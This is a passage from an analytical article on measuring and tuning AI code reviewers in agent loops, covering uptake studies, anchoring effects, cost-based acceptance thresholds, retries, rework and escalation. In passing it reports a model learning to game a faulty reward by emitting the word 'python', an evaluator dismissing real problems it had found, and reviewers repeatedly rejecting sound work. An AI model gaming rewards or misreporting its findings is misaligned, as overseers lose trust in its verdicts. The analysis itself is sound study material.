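| ai-codereviewer | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| code-review-gpt | 0.9% | 1.1% |

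The last column leaves out vague comments and those with an unclear outcome. The figures in the middle column are shares of all comments, although the paper's discussion presents them as shares of "valid" comments. A comment only had to be specific enough to act on to count as valid, so a clear request to guard `can_delete` against documents without owners would qualify, even though the crash it is meant to prevent cannot happen.

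These tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, so the low rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. With ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers addressed 16.4% of the specific comments from GPT-4 models and 5.5% of those from GPT-3.5. They also addressed a larger share when someone had requested the review (12.8%) than when it ran automatically (6.8%).

Authors with at most 124 earlier commits to the project addressed about 16% of the tools' specific comments, while the most experienced authors addressed 3%. Newcomers' code may contain more real defects, and experienced authors may work on projects with worse tools, but some of the gap probably reflects newcomers' greater willingness to follow the advice.

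### Threads marked as resolved

Rates are much higher when researchers count every comment whose thread someone has marked as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for 54,713 comments from three coding agents in 341 Python projects on GitHub. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

The home appliance maker Beko required its developers to label each comment from a GPT-4 reviewer. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian et al., 2024) reports that developers labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "Resolved", a label meant for suggestions they had implemented. The share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

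Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have chosen "Resolved" for suggestions they had not implemented. They counted 157 commits after reviews. If those commits and the "Resolved" comments come from the same pull requests, there were between six and seven such comments per commit. One commit can address several comments, so this doesn't prove that the labels were wrong.

The reviewer does not seem to have saved Beko time. The average pull request took 8 hours 20 minutes to close, up from 5 hours 52 minutes before Beko adopted the tool, although the time roughly halved in one of the three projects. Human reviewers wrote about as many comments as before. Of 22 developers surveyed, 14 thought code quality had improved slightly. Some of the paper's authors work at Beko. The before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, such as summer holidays.

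### What happens in the threads that stay open

Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the study by Cynthia and colleagues got a reply. The researchers read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had answered the agent, and they sorted all but four into ten patterns.

| Pattern | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Developer accepted the suggestion but left the thread open | 114 |
| The code was that way on purpose | 112 |
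| The suggestion was incorrect | 67 |
| Developer disagreed or questioned the claim | 39 |
| The point needed more discussion | 36 |
| Developer passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Developer put the change off until later | 25 |
| Developer accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| Developer dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |

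Cynthia and colleagues put only four discussions in their subcategory for hallucinations, which covers comments based on fabricated assumptions. Hallucinated objections as defined here are more common, since they would include most of the other 63 incorrect suggestions and many of the 37 cases in which an agent objected to behaviour that the developers wanted. In one case, the agent objected that an alert disappeared late, and the developer replied that this was intended.

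These counts are based on the developers' replies, which nobody checked for accuracy, so a reply such as "I don't think there's a bug here" could be wrong.

### Why these rates are not precision

The share of findings that developers act on, or uptake, depends on precision *P*, but also on the share *a* of real findings they act on and the share *h* of false findings they act on:

uptake = *Pa* + (1 − *P*)*h*.

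Suppose 60% of a reviewer's findings are real, and developers act on 90% of the real ones and 50% of the false ones. Uptake, the share of all findings they act on, is then 74%. It is also 74% if 90% of the findings are real and developers act on 80% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. If precision stays at 90% but busy developers act on only 20% of the real findings and 5% of the false ones, uptake is 18.5%. Beko's and CodeRabbit's rates could therefore come from equally precise reviewers.

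Developers have reasons to act on findings that are false or trivial. At Beko, an open comment blocked the merge, and a trivial change such as renaming `doc` to `document` takes less time than arguing about it. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of comments without one. Ease of applying the change may explain the difference, but comments with code may also be better.

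By the same measure, developers accepted about 67% of comments on functional defects and 74% of those on matters such as documentation, naming and structure. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by shifting its comments away from functional defects and towards these other matters.

Counts of accepted comments can also miss good findings. Cynthia and colleagues found that the developer had accepted the comment in about a quarter of the open threads they read. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that Google's developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of code review comments from the company's AutoCommenter tool. The researchers estimated how many of the comments developers had resolved by checking whether the model would still make the same comment after later changes. Unrelated edits could make a comment disappear, so this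 method can also count a comment as resolved when nobody acted on it.

### Closed threads and repaired defects

A developer can accept a correct finding, close the thread and leave the defect in place. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. A developer reformats the line, which makes the comment "outdated" although the bug remains. The next change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third moves the check into a helper function and fixes the bug completely, but a later edit to the helper lets zero through again.

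Alenezi built 441 histories like this from small Python programs and ran hidden tests to find which versions still had the defect. The table shows how often each of four ways of tracking a comment marked a version as fixed when it still had the defect.

| Method | Defective versions called fixed |
|---|---|
| Count the comment as resolved once its lines change | 73% |
| Rerun only the reviewer's own example when relevant code changes | 37% |
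| Run three checks, but stop once they pass | 30% |
| Rerun the three checks whenever relevant code changes | 11% |

These rates don't estimate how often defects survive on GitHub, because Alenezi chose the mix of edits and designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example. The 73% is also unrelated to Copilot's similar resolution rate.

A pipeline can apply the same idea by keeping the failing test that confirmed a finding and running it on every later version. If an agent responds to a comment on `can_delete` by replacing `is not None` with `!= None`, the line the reviewer commented on has changed, but a test in which an ordinary user tries to delete someone else's document still fails.

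People can disagree about what counts as a complete fix, even with good tests. Two sets of checks written separately for the same comments gave different results for 92 of 1,284 versions.

### Merge rates and "signal"

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the 281 agent-written pull requests that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The difference doesn't show that the review agents did badly. Maintainers may not have looked at some pull requests because they had little interest in the changes, and closing a pull request is the right outcome if the reviewer has found a fatal flaw.

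To explain the lower merge rate, Chowdhury and colleagues examined the 98 closed but unmerged pull requests that only agents had reviewed. They defined "signal" as the share of comments with keywords for critical problems, such as crashes and security holes, or important ones, such as poor performance or architecture. They checked the matches by hand.

The signal was 30% or less in 60% of these pull requests, 31–59% in 14%, 60–79% in 7%, and at least 80% in 18%. Twelve of the 13 tools had an average signal below 60%.

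Signal here depends on a comment's subject, whether or not the comment is true. The false claim that `can_delete` will crash would count as signal, and a correct remark that "this lets anyone through" might not. Some of the 13 tools are security scanners, including the one that reviewed the most pull requests in this group. The study didn't measure signal in merged pull requests, so it can't show that low signal led projects to abandon the unmerged ones.

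Results of this kind can depend on how researchers classify reviewers. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared how much independent review agent-written and human-written pull requests received. Which group received more depended on whether they counted the developer who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author.

### How a model's review directs attention

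*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the controlled experiment mentioned earlier, in which developers with model-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. They asked each developer to review three different programs, one from scratch, one starting from a GPT-4 review, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

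| | No model review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Two outside developers rated the planted issues the most severe on average and the additional issues from GPT-4 the least severe. Participants kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, so most of the extra findings in their reviews were minor points they had accepted from the model.

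GPT-4's reviews had named 42% of the planted issues on average. If the human reviewers had found the rest as readily as they found issues without help, the combined total would have been about 70%, but it stayed at 50%. People and GPT-4 may have found the same easy issues, but the reviewers also tended to stay on the lines that the model had flagged. This casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82% of bugs, because the estimate leaves out any such effect.

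Model reviews saved no measurable time, even when they listed every planted issue, because people still had to understand and check the comments. They also did not make reviewers more confident.

With only 24 reviews per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The regression estimate for GPT-4's reviews is compatible with anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. A current model would also identify more of the issues. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the model's review only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence theirs.

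### What developers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The table shows how many encountered each problem with AI reviews at least half the time.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
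| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Respondent worried about relying on AI too much | 46% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |

Missed issues rank ahead of nitpicks in the survey, as one would expect from the benchmarks. The 35% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that a third of the comments were wrong. Developers can't report bugs that nobody noticed, so the survey may understate missed issues.

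Despite these complaints, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, only 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% thought they reviewed faster. These results may be more favourable than those of the GPT-4 experiment because the models of 2026 are better, but people can also feel that they are reviewing better when they are only reporting more issues. Developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests, perhaps because those with the most to review were more likely to use it.

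About 9% of the invited developers took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

### The Linux kernel and curl

Accounts from individual projects describe the drawbacks in more detail, but striking cases get more attention than ordinary ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that public writing about code review over-represents vocal early adopters, vendors promoting their products and people looking back on an incident.

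Linux kernel developers disagree about how many of the objections raised by Sashiko, a model reviewer for kernel patches, are false. In a test on known bugs that human reviewers had missed, Sashiko caught about half. This is a strong argument for using it, since a kernel bug can reach a very large number of machines. But the test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many of Sashiko's objections are false.

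The developers who object to the tool reasonably complain that a false report takes almost no effort to generate, while a patch's author or a maintainer has to investigate it. Convincing false reports could also make the code worse, as one kernel commenter feared. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described people introducing problems by acting on AI comments that made "no sense".

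The curl project, which maintains a widely used program and library for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Some people sent in flaws that a model had invented, without checking them first, and the maintainers had to disprove each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg did not oppose the technology. In 2025, a researcher used AI tools to compile a list of possible problems in curl, which led to dozens of fixes. During 2026, invented reports became less of a problem and well-founded ones more common, so the maintainers had many reports that deserved attention. The rewards ended while the models were improving, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed to the change.

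## Setting the acceptance threshold in an agent loop

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm its mistakes cause. If the faulty `can_delete` ships, customers can lose documents. If the reviewer rejects a sound change, a coding agent may only spend a few minutes on pointless rework. A team that can roughly estimate both harms can work out where to set the acceptance threshold.

### The cost of one verdict

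Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection, and suppose for now that correct verdicts cost nothing. If a change has probability *p* of being flawed, accepting it costs *pA* on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Rejecting is cheaper when

*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

With *A* = 20 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The reviewer should then reject even a change that is 94% likely to be sound.

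The reviewer from the earlier example has a *d′* of 2.12, and 10% of the changes it reviews are flawed. Before the review, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 9. At the cut-off they should be 1 to 20, so the reviewer's impression there must be 9/20 = 0.45 times as likely for a flawed change as for a sound one. With normal distributions of equal spread, this puts the criterion at *c* = ln(0.45)/*d′*, or about −0.38. The table compares the expected loss per 1,000 changes at this setting and at others.

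| Flaws caught | Sound work rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (accept everything) | 0% | 2,000 |
| 42% | 1% | about 1,170 |
| 80% | 10% | 490 |
| 90% | 20% | 380 |
| **92%** | **25%** | **about 372** |
| 96% | 35% | about 400 |
| 100% (reject everything) | 100% | 900 |

Losses change little near the best setting, so the team doesn't need exact values for *A* and *R*. A reviewer that is much too lenient causes far greater losses than one that is slightly too strict.

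If both mistakes are weighted equally, the threshold rises to 50%. The best setting then catches only about half of the flaws and rejects 2% of sound changes. The best setting is also more lenient when flaws are rarer. With the original weights and only 2% of changes flawed, it catches 74% of flaws and rejects 7% of sound changes.

At the setting with the lowest loss in the table, 222 of the 314 rejections (71%) are wrong. Coverity's developers reported trouble once 30% of warnings were false. An *R* of 1 is therefore plausible only if software handles the false alarms. If people have to read them, *R* includes their time and the real defects they dismiss once they stop trusting the reviewer.

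### Choosing a cut-off from labelled changes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a reviewer gives each of many changes a 5% chance of being flawed, about 5% of them should be flawed. Suppose a reviewer gives a 2% chance to each change in a group, but 15% of them are flawed. The rule accepts them at an average loss of 3 per change, when rejecting them would bring an average loss of 0.85. Stated confidence can be much worse calibrated than this, as with the hardware reviewer that was fully confident about nearly every module.

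The probabilities only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for a closely related rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that avoids probabilities altogether by choosing cut-offs on the ROC curve that minimise total cost. A team can do this as follows:

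1. Collect sound and flawed changes with reliable labels, similar to those the reviewer will see in use.
2. Get a graded score for each change, such as the reviewer's stated confidence or the share of several reviews that reject it.
3. For each possible cut-off, calculate the cost per change, *bA*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *b*)*RF*, where *H* is the share of flaws caught and *F* the share of sound work rejected. The base rate *b* should come from the live stream, because the sample may contain extra flawed changes.
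4. Choose the cheapest cut-off and measure its error rates on other labelled changes.

Small samples leave the reviewer's catch rate uncertain. If the reviewer catches 92 of 100 flawed changes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 85% to 96%. In the example, false acceptances would then cost between about 80 and 300 per 1,000 changes.

Even so, a small sample can be enough to choose between configurations. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a small labelled pilot to choose, for example, how many attempts to make, how often to call a verifier and where to set its threshold. These choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best ones in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The forecasts from the pilot only had to rank the options correctly, so an error that affected all options equally did no harm.

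### When the same work comes back

In a loop, a rejected change goes back to the coding agent and then to the reviewer again. Suppose the agent resubmits a flawed change without fixing it, and the reviewer accepts flawed work 20% of the time. If the verdicts were independent, the reviewer would accept the change within five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Verdicts from the same model are usually far from independent. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the Django patches again at high effort, and no verdict changed (the 95% interval for the share that would change runs up to 16%). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled repeated votes from judges that compared pairs of answers. The correlation between a judge's errors across these votes was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. The table applies similar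 correlations to a reviewer that accepts 20% of flawed changes and rejects 10% of sound ones, using the beta-binomial model that fitted those votes well.

| Correlation between verdicts | Flawed change accepted at least once in five reviews | Sound change rejected five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 9% |

When a reviewer's verdicts are correlated across retries, it is less likely to accept flawed work on a retry, but it can also reject sound work repeatedly. A reviewer that treats every document as possibly lacking an owner will keep rejecting a correct `can_delete` until the agent adds a needless guard or something stops the loop.

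### Trying until something passes

When an agent answers each rejection with a new attempt, the reviewer gets another chance to accept something wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether weak models could match strong ones by trying until they passed. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests of two Python benchmarks, then used longer test suites to find the wrong ones. Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, even unlimited attempts could not make a weaker model as accurate as a single attempt by GPT-4o.

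They then applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Later attempts were riskier because programs for the easy tasks had already passed, leaving mostly hard tasks.

The models are old, but the limit follows from arithmetic. If a share *p* of attempts is correct, and the checker accepts a share *t* of correct attempts and *f* of wrong ones, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending with a correct answer can never exceed

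*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a reviewer that accepts 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, this ceiling is 98% when nine in ten attempts are sound, but only 33% when one in ten is. In the one-in-ten case, a single attempt has an 18% chance of ending in a false acceptance and a 9% chance of ending in a correct one. With up to five attempts, those chances rise to 53% and 26%. A real review loop can do better if the comments help the agent improve its next attempt, since the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being sound.

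Asking for more votes on each attempt can also lower precision among accepted answers. This happens when a majority vote raises false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found this effect on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### When a model trains on the verdicts

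Some developers also use verdicts as rewards in training, so a wrong verdict can change the model itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But when a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", another model's accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6% because it learned to produce the word.

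In theory, random errors scale the learning signal by Youden's *J*, though in one experiment false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same *J*. Researchers disagree about whether to maximise *J* or precision. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

A loop that stops at the first acceptance selects for whatever the reviewer tends to accept, even when the coding agent only revises its work in response to comments and does not learn in this way. A type of flaw that the reviewer consistently misses is therefore probably more dangerous in such a loop than an occasional random mistake.

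### What rework does to sound code

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B revise short Python programs three times, whether or not they were already correct. With up-to-date test results in the prompt, 82% of programs were correct after the first revision but only 67% after the second. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 85%, so later revisions were breaking programs that had been correct.

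If a revision repairs a wrong program with probability *α* and breaks a correct one with probability *β*, revising lowers the number of correct programs on average when the share already correct exceeds *α*/(*α* + *β*). With a neutral text in place of feedback, the 14B version of the model repaired 119 of 135 wrong programs and broke 17 of 135 correct ones. At these rates, asking it to revise would do harm on average if more than about 88% of the programs were already correct.

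This model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received a failure report from an earlier, wrong version, compared with 4 when the report described the current version. A pipeline should therefore record which version each finding describes, and discard or recheck the finding after the code changes.

These effects change the threshold. According to *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), the cut-off depends on how much greater the loss is from the wrong verdict than from the right one, for both flawed and sound work. Suppose *A* is still 20 and each round of rework adds a loss of 1. Rework fixes half of the flawed changes and breaks 10% of the sound ones, and the next review accepts 20% of flawed changes. If we ignore later rounds, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.4 for a false rejection and 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 3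 for a correct one. The threshold rises from 4.8% to 1.4/(20 − 3 + 1.4), or 7.6%. If rework broke half of the sound changes, the threshold would be 15%.

### When the loop should stop

A cap on rounds prevents endless rework, but the loop also needs a rule for changes that reach the cap. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates practice tasks for computer-using agents, logs and discards a task after five failed rounds. Most of the discarded tasks had ambiguous instructions or could not be solved as specified, so more rounds would not have helped. *FilingLoop* (2026), on the review of company disclosures, allows three exchanges and records any unresolved concerns.

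One protocol in *Adversarial Review* stops after two rounds and accepts whatever code the author has then. If the second round ends in a rejection, nobody reviews the final revision. It would be safer to keep the last version that passed its checks and mark the task as unresolved. Gao and colleagues tested a policy that kept such a version and admitted only patches that passed extra tests. The policy prevented all 13 losses of correct programs seen in 135 runs without it, but reduced repairs of wrong programs from 100 to 93.

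An agent loop should not treat a failed review as approval. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a review could return a plausible clean verdict even when truncation left only 1% of the input. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends defining every way a loop can end, never counting an error as success, and stopping when there is no progress or the budget runs out.

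Eventual acceptance is weak evidence that the reviewer was right. *FormaTheoria* (2026) used a blocking reviewer while translating 14 sections of mathematics into a formal language. The reviewer rejected 16 of 30 submissions and accepted every section by its fourth round. A reviewer that accepted submissions at random at the same rate would have accepted all 14 sections within four rounds about 31% of the time. *FormaTheoria* cautions that its results do not establish the reviewer's accuracy.

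### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A reviewer can also abstain and pass a change to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970, for classifiers in general. (That literature calls abstaining "rejection", which here means something else.) If a person's check costs *E* and gives the right answer, the reviewer should

- accept when *p* is below *E*/*A*,
- reject when *p* is above 1 − *E*/*R*,
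- and escalate in between.

A middle band of cases to send to a person exists only if *E* is less than *AR*/(*A* + *R*). With *A* = 20 and *R* = 1, that limit is about 0.95, so asking a person is worthwhile only if it costs slightly less than a false rejection.

Suppose instead that false rejections cost 5, because rework is slow and often breaks things, and that a person's check costs 2. The reviewer should accept below 10%, reject above 60% and escalate the rest. With a *d′* of 2.12 and a 10% base rate, it would escalate about 162 of every 1,000 changes and lower the total cost from about 830 to 660. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly insists on calculating how many changes would be escalated, because a threshold is useless if it sends people more than they can check. It also advises that people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

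Abstention helps only if the reviewer can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), automatic checks decided 36 of 121 cases and a weak model reviewed the other 85, abstaining on 13. When the system reached a decision, it rejected 82% of the defective work and 84% of the acceptable work, so its verdicts were not useful even with the option to abstain.

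### Comments, blocks and severity

An advisory reviewer leaves comments but cannot stop a change. Its false alarms take time to read but do no damage unless somebody acts on them, so it can report less certain findings than a blocking reviewer. Its true findings also prevent problems only if somebody acts on them. If an agent automatically applies every comment, the reviewer is no longer advisory in practice, because the agent acts on false alarms too.

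A severity label isn't enough to decide whether to block a change, because it estimates *A*, the harm if the finding is real, but not *p*, the chance that it is. With *R* = 1, a critical defect with an *A* of 100 justifies blocking once *p* exceeds about 1%, a major one with an *A* of 20 once *p* exceeds 4.8%, and a minor one with an *A* of 0.5 only once *p* exceeds 67%. A "critical" finding with a 0.5% chance of being real therefore should not block the change, while a "major" one with a 30% chance should.

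*PaperJury* (2026), a system for revising scientific papers, acts only on issues that it judges valid and fixable, and reverses edits that fail later checks. It then reviews the current manuscript afresh instead of continuing from the earlier comments.

### Tuning a lenient evaluator

Prithvi Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer whose evaluator dismissed real problems it had found, described in March 2026 how the system changed over time. Before each stage of the work, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what counted as finished. In a project to build a program for making video games, one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. If any criterion scored below the threshold, the whole stage failed.

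Rajasekaran corrected the evaluator's leniency by reading its logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting the prompt. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Rajasekaran reports no error rates, so the evaluator may have become stricter without becoming more accurate.

The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent on the game maker, but its game was playable, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. With a newer model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of each build. In a music program, the evaluator still found that users could not drag clips and that the record button captured no sound. But the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the newer model could handle reliably alone.

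The cost model gives the same result. Compared with accepting every change, the example reviewer at its best setting saves about 1.6 units per change at a 10% base rate and about 0.23 at 2%. A review that costs 0.5 units is therefore worth running at the 10% rate but not at 2%.

### Finding more flaws or raising fewer false alarms

The case for recall is that a coding agent can check many objections with little effort by running a test, while a missed flaw may reach users. Running the program can also catch a wrong correction. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer's suggestion introduced a new error, and the next run exposed it. This only works for errors that show up when the program runs.

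The argument for precision is that rework is risky and often achieves little. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and revised each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
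| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |

The same-model reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The solver changed three of them, and all three became wrong. It ignored the other 15 objections, but a solver that acted on more of them could have ended up below its original 52%.

The experiment does not show that leniency caused the better result, because gpt-oss-20b also discriminated better (a *d′* of about 2.2 against 1.5). The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could also be due to chance. Unreadable reviews, which made up 16% of gpt-oss-20b's total, counted as acceptances and made it look more lenient than it was.

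Giving every patch an extra review also seems to bring little gain on larger programming tasks. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an extra review changed whether the patch passed on only 10 of 500 tasks, but it altered 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after. Someone may have to read those changes even if they break nothing.

A pipeline can search for flaws with high recall and still require high precision before it acts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on mathematical proofs. Their system, OSVerify, proposes possible errors in the whole proof and in progressively smaller parts, then checks separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Valid proofs were rare and important to keep, so the researchers allowed at most 5% false rejections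 and compared how many invalid proofs each method rejected.

| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Competition problems (Putnam100) | Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over several reviews | 38% | 36% |
| Propose errors, then check each | 70% | 58% |
| Same, with a specially trained checker | 90% | 62% |

If 10% of the proofs for the competition problems were valid, an expert would read about 6.8 proofs for each valid one found using the vote, 3.8 using OSVerify and 2.0 using the trained checker. All three methods had the same limit on false rejections, and extra votes soon stopped helping, so the gain came from better separation of valid proofs from invalid ones.

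The comparison does not test how well a cut-off chosen on one set of proofs holds on new ones, so the false rejection rate could exceed 5% in use. The method also depends on the checker. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on the competition problems, the version with the untrained gpt-oss-120b checker had no usable cut-off and accepted every invalid proof.
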